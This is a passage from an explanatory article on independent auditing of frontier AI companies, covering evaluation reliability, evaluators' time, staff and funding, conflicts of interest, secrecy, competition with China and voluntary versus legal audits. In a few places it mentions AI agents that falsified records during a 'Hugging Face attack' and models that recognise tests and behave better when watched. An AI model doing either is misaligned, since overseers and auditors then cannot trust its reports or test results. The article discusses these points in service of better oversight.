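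OpenAI's November agreements give assessors much of the non-public material that level 2 calls for, but not the company-wide view it also requires. Level 4 may be even harder to reach than the proposal suggests, because an honest company could hand over records that its agents had falsified, as some agents did during the Hugging Face attack.

An audit can also go out of date within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. A separate body, with standards approved by the government, could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors.

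Several of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might do more auditing if companies adopted the proposal. Their experience makes the practical advice more credible, but they also have an interest in the conclusion that companies need more auditing.

### What evaluators can reliably test

Critics doubt that evaluators can yet audit AI systems reliably. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results become less reliable as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing many agents working together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether a result holds outside the test. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that the company is losing the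 ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

An unreliable test could do harm by giving false reassurance. A company might release a model it would otherwise have held back, and its customers might take fewer precautions, much as Peltzman expected people to drive less carefully in safer cars.

Evaluators can still be useful without predicting everything a model will do. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue goals far beyond their present task. An auditor can also check simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its test environment was cut off from the internet, and who received an alert. These checks depend more on access and persistence than on a mature science of evaluation, and they would have been relevant to the failures of 2026. OpenAI's four assessments largely omit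 such checks.

### Time, staff and money

Evaluators often lack the time to use the methods they have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. An industry standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

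Frontier laboratories have far more staff than the outside evaluators. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories of a petition to slow AI development made up 8 to 10 per cent of frontier laboratories' employees. That implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Apollo is sending six people to one of these companies, and the whole evaluation field has a few dozen organisations.

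Computing power is another constraint. Some OpenAI researchers each use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day, according to ITPro. At that rate, one researcher would use in about two months the $400,000 worth that METR used in its entire Hugging Face investigation. Because they had so few people, METR and Redwood had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

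METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but receives access and computing resources from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR admits that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some laboratory employees, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with company staff. Banning all such ties might leave hardly anyone qualified to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

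*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and companies, and standardising contracts so that developers can't shop for a friendly auditor. It also calls for new ways of paying auditors. A fund like Gujarat's could collect a levy from developers, assign an evaluator to each and pay a fixed fee. This would work less well in AI at first, because few qualified evaluators would be available.

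Insurers could pay for inspections instead, but they may also compete for customers by being lenient. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He therefore prefers a single specialised insurer for the compulsory cover he proposes, ideally one that the AI developers own jointly.

### Secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. The concern is reasonable because the field is small, people change jobs often, and a stolen training method may be worth more than any fine. The summer pilot at OpenAI suggests that physical precautions can reduce the risk, since the researchers never took a device off the premises. Financial auditors and outside security testers already see companies' secrets under strict contracts.

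Publication is harder to arrange, because a detailed report on a weakness could help someone exploit it. An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that an independent security expert, not the company, decide what is too dangerous to publish. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any important disagreement. The company could correct factual errors but could not block an embarrassing finding. This would remove a conflict of interest that remains even under Apollo's relatively good terms.

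### The lead over China

Another objection is that the United States could lose its lead in AI because of oversight. If American developers have to wait for evaluators and Chinese developers do not, the most capable models may eventually come from companies that American regulators can't regulate. The Super Intelligence Force's stated purpose is to ensure that the United States continues to lead the world.

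Some kinds of oversight delay development more than others. Giving SecureBio twenty business days instead of four would have taken about three more weeks. If the American lead were six months, for example, a three-week delay would use up about an eighth of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company can continue to train its next model while outsiders test the current one. An embedded evaluator who works alongside the developers may cause no delay. An overseer who could halt training would pose a greater threat to the lead.

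Audits could also help preserve the lead. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors check whether a company can protect its models from theft. If a foreign government copied a model's weights, the advantage it gave would disappear at once. Weak safety controls can also cause delays, as they did when OpenAI paused training and shelved a model.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a long licensing process than against a few weeks of outside testing. It is also stronger against oversight of military and cyber abilities, where a rival's lead might itself be dangerous, than against oversight of medical chatbots, where releasing an American product before a Chinese one does little for the people it injures.

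### Should audits stay voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary audits can point to how quickly AI changes. The National Law Review warns that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, and while evaluation is immature, a law might force companies to spend time on bad tests. OpenAI and its assessors can revise their arrangements after each project. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out.

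The main weakness of voluntary audits is that the company can set the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators need a legal mandate to change this. SecureBio's four days and the difference between Altman's promise in September and the contracts two months later support his view. If an evaluator refuses poor terms, the company may give access to a less demanding one instead.

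Most of the complaints are about time, access and publication, and a law could set minimum terms for these. It could leave testing methods, which much of the case for flexibility is about, to evaluators. The National Law Review describes a similar division, in which the government sets requirements for independence and reporting while companies and evaluators settle the technical details. The law could apply only to the few developers of frontier models, which would address much of Ferguson's concern about small competitors.

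A company can also bind itself to outside decisions without a law. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, recommend oversight bodies with funding the company can't withdraw, fixed terms, worldwide representation and some binding powers. Their board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to remove or restore content. By the board's count, Meta has also fully or partly adopted about three-quarters of the more than 300 non-binding recommendations.

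These figures come from the board itself, and restoring a post burdens Meta far less than delaying a major AI model would. But a similar body with power over releases would be broader than any of the embedded teams and stronger than the Accord's auditors. The closest existing equivalent may be Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board and could in principle stop a release. Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override its decisions under powers that few outsiders understand.
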